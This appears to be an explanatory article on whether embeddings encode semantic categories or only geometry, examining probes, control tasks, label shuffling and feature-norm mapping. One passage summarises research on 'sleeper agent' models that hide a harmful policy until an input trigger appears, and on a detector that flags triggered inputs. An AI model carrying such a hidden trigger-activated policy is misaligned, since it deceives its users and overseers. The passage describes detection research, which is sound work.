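# Whether Learned Embeddings Encode Semantic Categories or Only Geometric Structure

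## Embeddings, categories and the four questions involved

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a trained model uses to represent an item such as a word or an image. The numbers are coordinates that place the item in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where items of the same kind often lie near one another. In a language model's embeddings, for example, birds tend to be grouped together, apart from tools. Many researchers have taken this arrangement as evidence that the model has learned what a bird is, since nobody gave it a list of birds. Others object that the vectors have only geometric structure, meaning the distances, angles and neighbourhoods among them, and that the researcher supplies the category names. The dispute sharpened when experimenters replaced meaningful labels with random ones and some scores hardly changed.

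### From contexts to coordinates

Training sets the numbers in an embedding as a by-product of some prediction task. Older methods for words, such as word2vec and GloVe, learn from a single statistic, as *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains: how often each pair of words occurs close together in text. Raw counts would mostly reflect how common the words are, so the useful quantity compares the observed rate with chance. If P_i is the probability of word i, and P_ij the probability of finding i and j within the same short window, the comparison is roughly

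log( P_ij / (P_i · P_j) ),

which is zero when two words keep company no more often than chance would have it, and positive when they do so more often. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, set out how a table of such values, one for every pair of words, turns into vectors. One finds the table's leading eigenvectors (the patterns across words that account for most of its content) and keeps as many as the embedding is to have dimensions. Each word then receives its entry in every pattern, multiplied by the square root of that pattern's weight. Two words whose rows in the table look alike, because they occur alongside the same other words, end up with similar coordinates, even if they seldom occur alongside each other.

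Large language models are trained on a different task, predicting the next word of a text, with much the same effect. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained a model on a small set of sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". Their analysis uses a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. Each cell is 1 if the word ever follows the context and 0 otherwise, and each column's average is then subtracted. The table's main axis of variation has "apple" and "tulip" at one end and "dog" and "shark" at the other. The next axis separates the mammals from animals such as the trout and the eagle. The trained embeddings formed the same clusters, although the training task included no category labels. Plants clustered together because phrases like "uses sunlight for food" precede plant names.

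### Ways of reading a space

The simplest thing to measure in such a space is how close two items lie. Researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching coordinates, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. An item's nearest neighbours are the items with the highest similarity to it.

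A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict some property from a model's internal vectors without changing the model. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) gives the example of a model that rates the sentiment of a text and a probe that predicts parts of speech from the vectors in one of the model's layers. If the probe does well on items outside its training set, the vectors contain information that correlates with the property. A large critical literature examines what more one can conclude.

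For the properties themselves, many studies use feature norms, which are tables of concepts and the properties that people list or rate for them. *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) uses three sets of norms. The McRae norms cover 541 concrete nouns and 2,526 features, and each entry records how many of 30 participants listed the feature for the noun. In the Binder norms, people rated concepts from 0 to 6 on 65 scales, such as "bright". Property inference means training a predictor from embeddings to such a table in order to learn what the embeddings contain.

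Some of the listed features are hypernyms, which name a broader category that contains the concept. In the McRae norms, the hypernyms of "raven" are "bird", "animal" and "scavenger". Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017) observe in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* that researchers commonly use "semantic categories" to mean groups of this kind. But people can group words in almost unlimited ways, including by colour (the sun, lemons and honey) or slowness (snails, tractors and tortoises). A set of words that looks arbitrary may therefore be a good category by some other criterion, which complicates any experiment that relies on meaningless groups.

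### Reasoning from names

The question matters in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, because researchers name regions and directions of a space after concepts and then reason from the names. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built 28 named directions in the embeddings of Gemma, a family of language models from Google. For the direction from "cruel" to "kind", they took ten pairs of antonyms, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, scaled the differences to equal length and averaged them. They then measured a word's kindness by its cosine with this average. Across 301 words, such scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the direction. However, the directions were less separate than their names suggest. Pushing the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful"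 also made the model associate winter more strongly with "kind", and such side effects generally grew with the cosine between the two directions.

The name given to a direction matters more when the concept bears on safety. *From Stories to Features* (2026) constructs directions for concepts relevant to AI alignment and uses them to examine coding agents and jailbreak attacks, but warns that a high reading may come from a nearby or correlated direction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount a case where that warning applies. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the input and then follow a hidden harmful policy. They took prompts such as one in which the assistant answers yes to "Are you doing something dangerous?", averaged the model's internal vectors over them, and subtracted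 the average for the matching prompts with the answer no. Used as a detector, this difference ranked a triggered input above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The researchers explained that triggered and ordinary inputs lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The detector's success therefore does not show that they had located the model's representation of its own dangerousness.

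Automatically generated labels can also be wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports many extracted directions whose labels matched neither the inputs that activated them nor their effect on the output. *VASAE* (2026) names each direction after the closest vocabulary item and treats the name as a starting point for inspection. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers use such explanations when they compress or debug a model, and that a misleading one leads them to wrong conclusions about the whole system.

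### Five words and four questions

A two-dimensional space with five words is enough to show what people disagree about. Let raven be (5, 1), robin (5, 2), bat (4, 2), hammer (1, 5) and saw (2, 5), where "bat" means the animal. Their pairwise cosines are as follows.

| | raven | robin | bat | hammer | saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| raven | 1 | 0.983 | 0.965 | 0.385 | 0.546 |
| robin | 0.983 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.546 | 0.690 |
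| bat | 0.965 | 0.997 | 1 | 0.614 | 0.747 |
| hammer | 0.385 | 0.546 | 0.614 | 1 | 0.983 |
| saw | 0.546 | 0.690 | 0.747 | 0.983 | 1 |

No two animals fall below 0.965, and no animal reaches 0.75 with a tool, so similarity separates animals from tools cleanly. It does worse with birds. Robin's nearest neighbour is the bat, at 0.997, and the raven comes after it at 0.983. (By straight-line distance the two tie, each exactly one unit from robin, so even "nearest" depends on the measure.)

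*Can a probe read category membership from the vector?* In this space it can, because the rule "first coordinate above 4.5" separates raven and robin from the bat and both tools. But the rule "coordinates adding up to more than 6.5" separates robin and saw from the rest just as cleanly, and those two don't form a category anyone has named. With few items and many dimensions, a probe can find a rule for almost any grouping, so researchers test it on items left out of its training and compare results for real labels with results for arbitrary ones. The probe may also detect a different property from the one on the label. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category whose accuracy may come from information about which individual word is present. Someone who answers "only geometry" to this question means that the probe's score does not depend on the category as such,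 and that any grouping that followed the layout of the points would have scored as well.

*Can a probe detect anything beyond overall similarity?* Even if the probe finds the birds, including new ones, it might still be exploiting general resemblance, since most birds resemble other birds. In the toy space, robin is close to bat overall, but the first coordinate alone separates them. If that coordinate also separated birds from other things among new words, including birds that resemble few other birds, the vectors would encode category identity (which category an item belongs to) separately from similarity. *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* (2018) applies this idea by comparing closeness in the full space with a classifier's output, to test whether embeddings capture a property shared by otherwise dissimilar things. *Semantic projection* (2018) projects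 word vectors onto lines within the space and recovers several distinct features of the same objects, which is more than a single similarity score could provide. A single direction is also geometric, so "only geometry" here means "only nearness in the full space".

Neither answer tells us whether *the model uses the information*. Researchers train the probe after the model and apart from it, Belinkov points out, so its accuracy shows a correlation and leaves the model's own predictions out of account. Imagine that the model behind the five words has one job, to complete "it is made of" with "flesh" or "steel", and that it does so by checking whether the second coordinate exceeds 3.5. A probe can read "bird" from its vectors, yet "bird" makes no difference to its output. One way to detect this is to delete the information and observe the result. In amnesic probing, as Barez and colleagues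 describe it, the experimenter takes the direction w that a probe has found and strips from each vector h its component along w:

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w.

With w = (1, 0), every first coordinate drops to zero. Robin and the bat both become (0, 2), so no probe can distinguish them, but the model still completes all five sentences the same way. If the output had changed, that would have been evidence that the model uses the deleted information, provided the deletion had removed nothing else. Unchanged output is weaker evidence that the information is unused in a large model, because the model may hold the same information in several places. Unused information does occur in practice. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. Here "only geometry" means that a pattern is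 present in the vectors but plays no part in the computation, even if it matches the bird category perfectly.

The remaining question is whether the distances alone determine which category is which. Without the bat, the other four points are mirror images across the diagonal, so swapping raven with hammer and robin with saw leaves every distance and cosine unchanged. Someone given the table of cosines without the words could see two close pairs but couldn't tell which pair was the birds and which was the tools. Including the bat breaks the symmetry because one group then has three members. Someone who already knew that the list held three animals and two tools could then identify the groups, but the distances alone don't provide that knowledge. In this dispute, "only geometry" means a pattern of relations with no names attached, and the objection would still apply even if the model relied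 on that pattern in everything it did.

### Two views of the same success

Published positions fall roughly into two camps. Herasimchyk and colleagues hold that successful prediction reflects shared geometry, not category knowledge. Embeddings and feature norms place many of the same concepts close together, so a successful mapping from one to the other doesn't show that the embeddings contain any particular property. As part of their case, they report that replacing the correct hypernyms with random ones barely lowered the score. They accept that the two spaces probably resemble each other for a common reason, since two animals have more in common than an animal and a building, but they consider this a correlation, not an explanation. In a follow-up from the same group, Abdelhalim and colleagues attribute the high scores to artefacts of the method and the structure of the datasets.

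On the opposite view, category knowledge is nothing more than suitable geometry. Barez and colleagues adopt a working definition that fits this view well. They define a feature as a geometric structure in a model's activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it. Nava and Wyart describe a more specific proposal by Park and colleagues, in which moving along the direction from "bird" to "fish" changes the kind of animal a model represents without changing the probability that it is an animal. In a space with that property, the inner product of a word's vector with the "animal" direction tests whether the word belongs to that category, and a second direction, perpendicular to the first, tests for birds. Nava and Wyart find approximately this arrangement in both word2vec and Gemma, and they trace it to how often pairs of words occur near each other.

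## What a random label removes

Experimenters who replace real labels with random ones may be following any of several procedures, and each destroys something different.

### Three replacements on five words

Let item i have the vector v_i and the label y_i, which in the five-word example is "animal" or "tool". Renaming swaps the names of the groups but keeps their members together. The experimenter chooses a permutation π of the names and gives item i the label π(y_i). Raven, robin and bat are now labeled "tool", and hammer and saw are labeled "animal". A classifier that output "animal" whenever the first coordinate exceeded 3 now outputs "tool", and it is still right about all five words.

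The same holds for any classifier that treats labels as bare names and learns them afresh. A linear probe, for example, computes

softmax(Av + b),

where A has a row of weights for each label, b has a constant for each label, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Suppose that some A and b fit the original labels. Reordering the rows of A and the entries of b by π gives a probe that fits the renamed labels exactly as well, on the training items and on new ones. Retraining therefore leads to the same accuracy, apart from small variations due to random starting values. This is as true of pure noise as of the best embeddings, so an unchanged score after renaming is no evidence about meaning. (Names do matter to a model that reads them as words, as in experiments on training with renamed words.)

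Regrouping shuffles the labels among the items, so item i receives the label of a randomly chosen item σ(i). Each group keeps its size, but its members can change. Three "animal" labels and two "tool" labels can be assigned to the five words in ten ways, one of which is correct. A straight line separates the two groups in five of the ten, including the one that groups bat with hammer. Because a line can also separate incorrect groupings, the test should leave out each word in turn and give it the label of its nearest neighbour by cosine. The correct grouping scores five out of five, and the other nine average 1.7.

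Groups don't score higher on this test just because they are meaningful. Separating the birds, raven and robin, from the other three words scores only three out of five, because robin and bat are each other's nearest neighbours. Separating robin and bat from the rest scores four, even though that pair isn't a named category. Regrouping tests whether the groups match the space as a particular classifier uses it.

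Giving each word a fixed arbitrary label differs from regrouping only when words recur. Many language models give each occurrence of a word its own vector, which depends partly on the surrounding sentence. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin for each of the five words and labels every occurrence of that word with the result. In a new sentence, raven has the vector (5, 1.1) instead of (5, 1), and the second coordinates of the other words also rise by 0.1. The nearest-neighbour classifier labels all five new occurrences correctly, however the coins fell, because each lies closest to the earlier occurrence of the same word. Its label for a sixth word would be correct only by chance. A high score here means that the classifier can distinguish individual words and reproduce the label assigned to each.

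Shuffling labels among examples is easily confused with renaming the groups. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), which studies systems that answer from retrieved documents, uses probes to sort the internal vectors of thirteen language models into three "evidence states". The probes are right 69% to 91% of the time with the real labels, but only about 33% of the time, which is chance, after a shuffle. Because the shuffle regrouped the examples, the drop shows that the original three groups match differences among the vectors. It doesn't show that the probes depend on "meaningful" labels, as the paper concludes, since calling the groups red, green and blue would have left the score unchanged. Similarly, what the random hypernyms used by Herasimchyk and colleagues show depends on whether those hypernyms broke up the groups or only renamed them.

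### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used the fixed label per word as a check on probes. They worried that a probe with enough capacity and training data might learn a task by itself, so its accuracy would be weak evidence about the vectors. Their main test was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags, on vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model that takes context into account.

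The procedure distinguishes word types, the distinct entries in the vocabulary, from tokens, their individual occurrences. For each type v, Hewitt and Liang draw a tag C(v) at random, with about the same frequencies as the real tags. Every token of that type then receives C(v), whatever its context, so a sentence x_1, …, x_T has the control labels

C(x_1), C(x_2), …, C(x_T).

They train one probe on the real tags and another of the same design on the control labels, test both on sentences outside the training set, and subtract:

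selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The control labels of different types are unrelated, so the probe has to memorise each one separately. Its highest possible score is the share of test tokens whose types occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

The table compares linear probes with multilayer probes, which pass the vector through an intermediate layer of units, so their boundaries can be curved. All figures are percentages or differences between percentages.

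| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real tags and more than 21 points higher on the random control tags. Shrinking it to 10 units barely reduced its tagging accuracy but removed much of its capacity to memorise. Dropout, a common remedy for over-complex probes that switches off random units during training, did not reliably help. On the harder task of identifying the word on which each word grammatically depends, the multilayer probe scored higher with the control labels (93.0) than with the real ones (92.3).

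Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Earlier studies had found ELMo's first layer slightly better than its second for part-of-speech tagging. Hewitt and Liang added a partly random baseline, Proj0, which keeps ELMo's word vectors but processes their context with an untrained network. These are the results for linear probes, with control accuracy calculated by subtracting selectivity from tagging accuracy.

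| Vectors | Real tags | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe is barely more accurate on the second layer than on the untrained baseline. But individual words are harder to recognise from the second layer's vectors, so Hewitt and Liang infer that more of the probe's success there must come from other properties that emerged in training. The inference is plausible, but it treats the control score as a measurement of the vectors, even though they state in the same paper that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself".

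### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve the control task. The table returns the training label for a familiar word and the most common label for a new one. If 3% of test tokens were new words and the most common label covered 15% of those, the table would be right about 97.5% of the time (1 − 0.03 × 0.85). Researchers who choose probes for their selectivity therefore favour ones that are bad at memorising, although memorisation is part of linguistic competence, most obviously in learning words. Pimentel and colleagues also object that control labels remove ambiguity. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same tag in the control task.

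Hewitt and Liang could accept the lookup-table objection, since they state nearly the same ceiling themselves and a pure memoriser should pass a test of memorisation. The objection does show that the test measures only whether a probe can memorise. A probe that can memorise thousands of words may still read the part of speech from the vectors on the real task.

Pimentel and colleagues go further and reject the choice between "the vectors encode it" and "the probe learned it". In their view a probe should estimate the mutual information between the tags T and the vectors R,

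I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about a word's tag and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once one has the vector. An imperfect probe overestimates the remaining uncertainty, so the best-performing probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. They apply this to an error that Hewitt and Liang had held against the multilayer probe, which often tagged the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspected that an expressive probe combines cues in ways that misrepresent the model. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the multilayer probe makes fewer errors overall, so relying on the simpler one would mislead more often.

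Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge an awkward consequence of their definition, which is that the vectors from a contextual model such as BERT contain exactly as much information about the tags as the raw text does. The model almost certainly gives different vectors to different sentences, so in principle one could reconstruct the sentence from its vectors. A good representation makes the information easier for a probe to extract, but they leave ease of extraction to future work.

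In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) replied that the distinction between rich vectors and a probe that learns the task is valid in information-theoretic terms. They also examined control functions, which Pimentel and colleagues had proposed as an alternative to random labels. Control functions keep the labels and degrade the vectors, for instance by reducing each vector to the identity of its word. According to Zhu and Rudzicz, random labels and control functions have the same errors apart from irrelevant terms, and their results agree closely in practice.

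*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures ease of extraction by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors, including the bits needed to describe the probe. On the model's lowest layer, a probe with 500 units in each hidden layer scored 93.5% on the linguistic task and 96.2% on the control task, a selectivity of −2.7. With 50 units, it scored 93.7% and 93.1%, so selectivity became positive. The description length for the real labels was 161 kilobits with both probes, while for the control labels it was 268 kilobits with the larger probe and 314 with the smaller. This supports Hewitt and Liang's idea that real and arbitrary labels differ in how hard they are to learn, but it also shows that comparing accuracies can miss that difference.

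In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) got a more damaging result when they tried to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They reasoned that if only the probe learns the control task, the probe's score should not depend on the vectors. They compared GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with a copy whose parameters they had randomly reset. They used two ordinary probes and a prompting method, which trains a set of vectors to place before the input and reads the answer from the model's next-word prediction.

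| Method | Trained GPT-2: real tags | Trained GPT-2: control | Reset GPT-2: real tags | Reset GPT-2: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

Control accuracy fell in all three cases, most sharply for prompting. A probe can memorise labels for words only if the vectors make the words recognisable, and the trained model's vectors do this better. (Proj0 made words easier to recognise than ELMo's own layers did, perhaps because it kept the trained word vectors.) The drop in control accuracy undermines the claim that the control score depends only on the probe. It also weakens the interpretation, in the survey by Barez and colleagues, that high selectivity indicates that the vectors encode the property, because selectivity can also be high when the vectors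 make individual words hard to recognise.

Recent work shows the same dependence in other forms. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two properties of grammatical structure throughout the training of two language models, because a probe can read word identity from the vectors more easily than it can read either property. In tasks about short word sequences, the training and test sets share no sequences, so the control probe cannot recall any test labels from training. Its score is negative, meaning its predictions are worse than guessing the average, and subtracting that score makes selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

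Control tasks are still useful. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes for an object's colour ranked the right answer in their top ten at least 82% of the time in all six models. The control probes did as well or better, so the paper withdrew a finding that would otherwise have looked strong. For hypernyms, real probes on two Gemma models reached at least 93% and control probes at most 20%, a gap too large to be explained by a general ability to memorise arbitrary pairings.

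### Random vectors in place of random labels

Another way to test a result is to keep the real labels and randomise the vectors or the network that produces them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scans found regions predictive of social emotions. The paper warns that probing and other methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, and it recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative.

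In *On the Learnability of Concepts*, Sutton and Cristianini (2020) randomised the labels and the vectors separately. Their real categories were ten word lists that psychologists had compiled on subjects such as family, anger and work. They trained a linear classifier on half of a list and an equal number of words from outside it, then tested it on the other half and a new set of outside words. They repeated this 1,000 times for each list and also ran it on 1,000 random lists. Random guessing would score 0.5 on this test.

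| | Real lists, average accuracy | Random lists |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe vectors | 0.884 to 0.937 | 0.500 on average, 0.547 at best |
| Random vectors | 0.494 to 0.506 | 0.496 on average, 0.570 at best |

The classifier works only with both real lists and real embeddings. In random vectors, the position of "mom" is unrelated to the position of "cousin", so a rule that fits one half of the family list fails on the other. The rule succeeds on both halves with GloVe, so the lists match a structure in the embeddings that comes from the statistics of text. That structure might still be only general similarity among the words.

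Random vectors score at chance here because all the test words are new. When test words also appear in the training data, an arbitrary code can do very well by identifying them. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with a code that initially recorded only which word was present. For English, BERT's vectors reduced the uncertainty about a word's part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.23, a 94% reduction. The arbitrary code reduced it to 0.64 bits, an 82% reduction, so beating chance would have been far too easy a test.

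A randomised vector is not always a baseline for chance. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) multiplies real vectors by a random matrix, which compresses each to 64 numbers. The paper treats this as a comparison between full and compressed vectors, because the compressed ones keep some of the original information. To test whether the labels are associated with the vectors at all, it shuffles the training labels instead.

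### Permutation tests in current practice

A single shuffle may do unusually well or badly by luck. A permutation test repeats it many times and counts how often random labels score at least as well as the real ones. If b of m shuffles do so, then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1),

and researchers conventionally require p to be below 0.05. The five-word example is small enough to list every grouping. Only the correct one scores five out of five, so p is 1/10, and with so few items even a perfect score cannot meet the convention.

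*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) applies permutation tests to large models pretrained on EEG, recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. It also compares the models with stronger conventional methods and with randomly initialised copies, and checks whether further training helps only when the training labels are correct. The scores below are AUROC values, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. REVE and BIOT are two of the five models, and each row uses 100 shuffles.

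| Task | Real labels | Shuffled labels, mean ± standard deviation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or other activity (REVE) | 0.793 | 0.502 ± 0.010 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy (BIOT) | 0.836 | 0.503 ± 0.073 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia (BIOT) | 0.687 | 0.498 ± 0.090 | 0.0198 |
| Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia (REVE) | 0.670 | 0.517 ± 0.106 | 0.0990 |

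In the last row, nine of the 100 shuffles matched or beat the real diagnoses, and Zare concludes that the test did not establish that the score depends on the labels. The test also does not show that REVE's vectors lack information about the diagnoses. The probe had one averaged vector for each of only 59 people, and random divisions of a group that small often score far from 0.5.

The unit of shuffling also matters. In the BIOT tests, Zare shuffled diagnoses among participants and gave all of a person's four-second segments the same label. Shuffling the segments separately would have treated more than 11,000 of them as independent evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses shuffled labels to test whether its probes, which distinguish "recovering" from "failed" hidden states, could score well just by inferring a state's position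 in the sequence. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves the position's success rate but breaks the link to individual states. Position alone cannot explain the probes' scores, because all 50 scored higher than this within-position control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

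An embedding can pass a permutation test even if training did not put the information there. BIOT scored 0.836 on Alzheimer's disease against healthy controls, well above its score with shuffled labels, but a randomly initialised copy scored 0.835. On a Korean dataset that includes patients with dementia, REVE scored higher with random parameters than with pretrained ones, 0.667 against 0.570. Pretraining did help on seizures, raising the score from 0.691 to 0.793.

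A permutation test also doesn't confirm that a label names what the probe detected. For every model Zare tested, a probe perfectly identified which of two datasets a recording came from, with an AUROC of 1.000, and shuffling the labels reduced the AUROC to about 0.5. The embeddings clearly separate the two datasets. But the datasets differ in equipment, preprocessing, population and diagnoses, and Zare does not claim to know which of these differences the probe detected.

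### Which replacement answers which question

Randomly regrouping the items tests whether a probe can predict category membership from the vectors, provided that the test items are new and there are enough items and shuffles. Giving each word a fixed random label also estimates how well the probe could have done by recognising words it saw in training. Random vectors and randomly initialised networks help show whether the result depends on what the model learned.

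Ordinary regrouping breaks up clusters of similar items along with the categories, so it cannot show that a probe detects anything beyond overall similarity. Distinguishing categories from similarity requires a comparison that holds similarity fixed, as the within-position shuffle does for position.

Replacing a probe's labels cannot show whether the model uses the information, because the comparison never includes the model's output. Renaming the categories is relevant only to whether the distances between embeddings determine which category is which. A retrained probe succeeds however the names are assigned, because the training labels supply them, so its success cannot show that the distances alone would be enough to determine the names.

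## The random-hypernym experiment and what its result supports

Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced the hypernyms in the McRae norms with random ones and left every other feature in place. They drew new hypernyms for each concept separately, which regrouped the concepts rather than just renaming their categories. A raven and a robin, for example, would rarely share a category afterwards. The score for predicting the features from BERT's embeddings fell from 0.25 to 0.23. The significance of this small drop depends on how the score works and how much hypernyms contributed to it before the change.

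### From embeddings to feature lists

The embeddings came from layer 0 of BERT, where a word's vector has 768 numbers and does not yet include information from the surrounding sentence. When BERT splits a word into pieces, the word's embedding is the average of the pieces' vectors.

They predicted three tables of norms. The McRae table has a row for each noun and a column for each feature. People listed 13.4 features per noun on average, so more than 99% of the cells are zero. The Buchanan norms, which cover 3,981 features and 4,436 concepts, including verbs and adjectives, are just as sparse. The Binder table is dense. After the researchers removed a duplicate concept and three incomplete scales, it had ratings for all 534 remaining concepts on all 62 remaining scales.

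They tested the predictions on new concepts by dividing the concepts into ten parts and predicting each part after training on the other nine.

### Two methods with one bottleneck

A linear map from 768 coordinates to the 2,526 McRae features needs about 1.9 million weights, and only about 487 concepts are available to fit them in each round. Partial least squares regression (PLSR) copes with this by first compressing each vector to k numbers. Leaving out constants, its prediction for a vector x is

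ŷ = B(Ax),

where the matrix A reduces 768 coordinates to k, and B expands the k numbers into a value for every feature. PLSR chooses the k directions along which embeddings and features vary together most strongly. With k = 25, the value chosen for McRae, A and B have about 82,000 weights between them.

The usual alternative is a neural network with one hidden layer of k units:

ŷ = B tanh(Ax).

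The tanh function squashes each of the k numbers into the range from −1 to 1. Without it, the network would be a linear map whose matrix BA has rank at most k. Fitting the best such map is called reduced-rank regression. PLSR has the same rank limit but chooses its directions by covariance. Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore expected the two methods to perform alike, and they did. PLSR scored 0.25, 0.18 and 0.74 on the three tables, and the network scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.71.

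Earlier studies had often preferred PLSR, usually with k between 50 and 300. The researchers attribute its apparent advantage to poor choices of k. When they raised k from 25 to 300 on McRae, PLSR's score on the training concepts rose from 0.33 to 0.79, but its score on new concepts fell from 0.25 to 0.24, and its mean squared error on them rose from 0.67 to 0.93.

The bottleneck also limits what the mapping can express, because every predicted row is a mixture of the same 25 patterns, each of which assigns a value to all 2,526 features. These patterns work well for features that occur together across many concepts, such as "has feathers", "has a beak" and "lays eggs", but have little capacity to represent a feature that only a few concepts have.

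### Scores and controls

For the sparse tables, the researchers took the ten features with the highest predicted values and compared them with the features that people had listed. If h of the ten are correct and people listed n features, precision is h/10 and recall is h/n. Their harmonic mean simplifies to

F1@10 = 2h / (10 + n).

If people listed 13 features for "raven" and three of the top ten predicted features are among them, F1@10 is 6/23, or 0.26. For the Binder norms, the measure was Spearman's ρ, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

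Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the ordinary mapping with several controls:

- For the self-mapping ceiling, they predicted a table from itself, so that the input contained all the information in the target.
- For the dense random control, they replaced every value in a table with a random number.
- For the shuffled control, they gave each concept as many random features as it had real ones.
- For the random-hypernym control, they set a concept's true hypernyms to zero and assigned it the same number of others. A raven might become a fruit, a musical instrument and a building.
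- For the character-length control, they filled each cell with the difference in length between the concept's name and the feature's name.

The table gives the PLSR results.

| Source → target | McRae (F1@10) | Buchanan (F1@10) | Binder (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT → real norms | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real norms → themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| BERT → dense random values | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
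| Dense random values → themselves | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| BERT → shuffled features | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Shuffled features → themselves | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| BERT → norms with random hypernyms | 0.23 | – | – |
| BERT → character-length differences | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Character-length differences → themselves | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

Only the McRae norms mark which features are hypernyms, so the researchers ran that control on McRae alone. For character lengths on Binder, their text reports a score of 0.73, not significantly different from 0.74, but their table lists 0.71, with 0.73 as the ceiling. The researchers may have copied the figure in the text from the wrong column, but either figure is very close to the score for real ratings.

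### The argument from random hypernyms

The inference has three steps:

1. Embeddings reflect taxonomic relations, so a score that measured the knowledge shared by embeddings and norms would fall sharply if the hypernyms became random.
2. With random hypernyms, the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23.
3. The score therefore does not measure shared knowledge.

Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that a good score with this method does not prove that the embeddings contain the properties in the table. They do not conclude that BERT lacks category knowledge, and they find the small fall surprising because earlier evidence shows that similarity in embeddings correlates with taxonomic similarity.

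The weak point is the expectation that F1@10 would fall sharply. The measure pools all of a concept's features, so corrupting one kind can lower the score by no more than that kind had contributed. The researchers don't report what share of McRae features are hypernyms, or how many hypernyms the original mapping got right. Their averages allow a rough estimate of how far the score could have fallen, though the researchers didn't make this estimate themselves.

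With n = 13.4, a score of 0.25 corresponds to 0.25 × 23.4 / 2, or about 2.9 correct features in the top ten, and a score of 0.23 to about 2.7. The corruption reduced the number of correct features by about 0.23 per concept, or about one for every four concepts. Because the published scores are rounded, the true loss could be from about 0.12 to 0.35. The next table shows how far the score would have fallen if the mapping had lost every correct hypernym and gained no other correct features.

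| Correct hypernyms in the original top ten, per concept | Score after losing all of them | Reported loss as a share of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 47% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 23% |

The published fall to 0.23 is possible whether the original mapping correctly listed one hypernym for every four concepts or one for every concept. In the first case, the fall is practically the largest possible. In the second, most of the expected loss did not appear.

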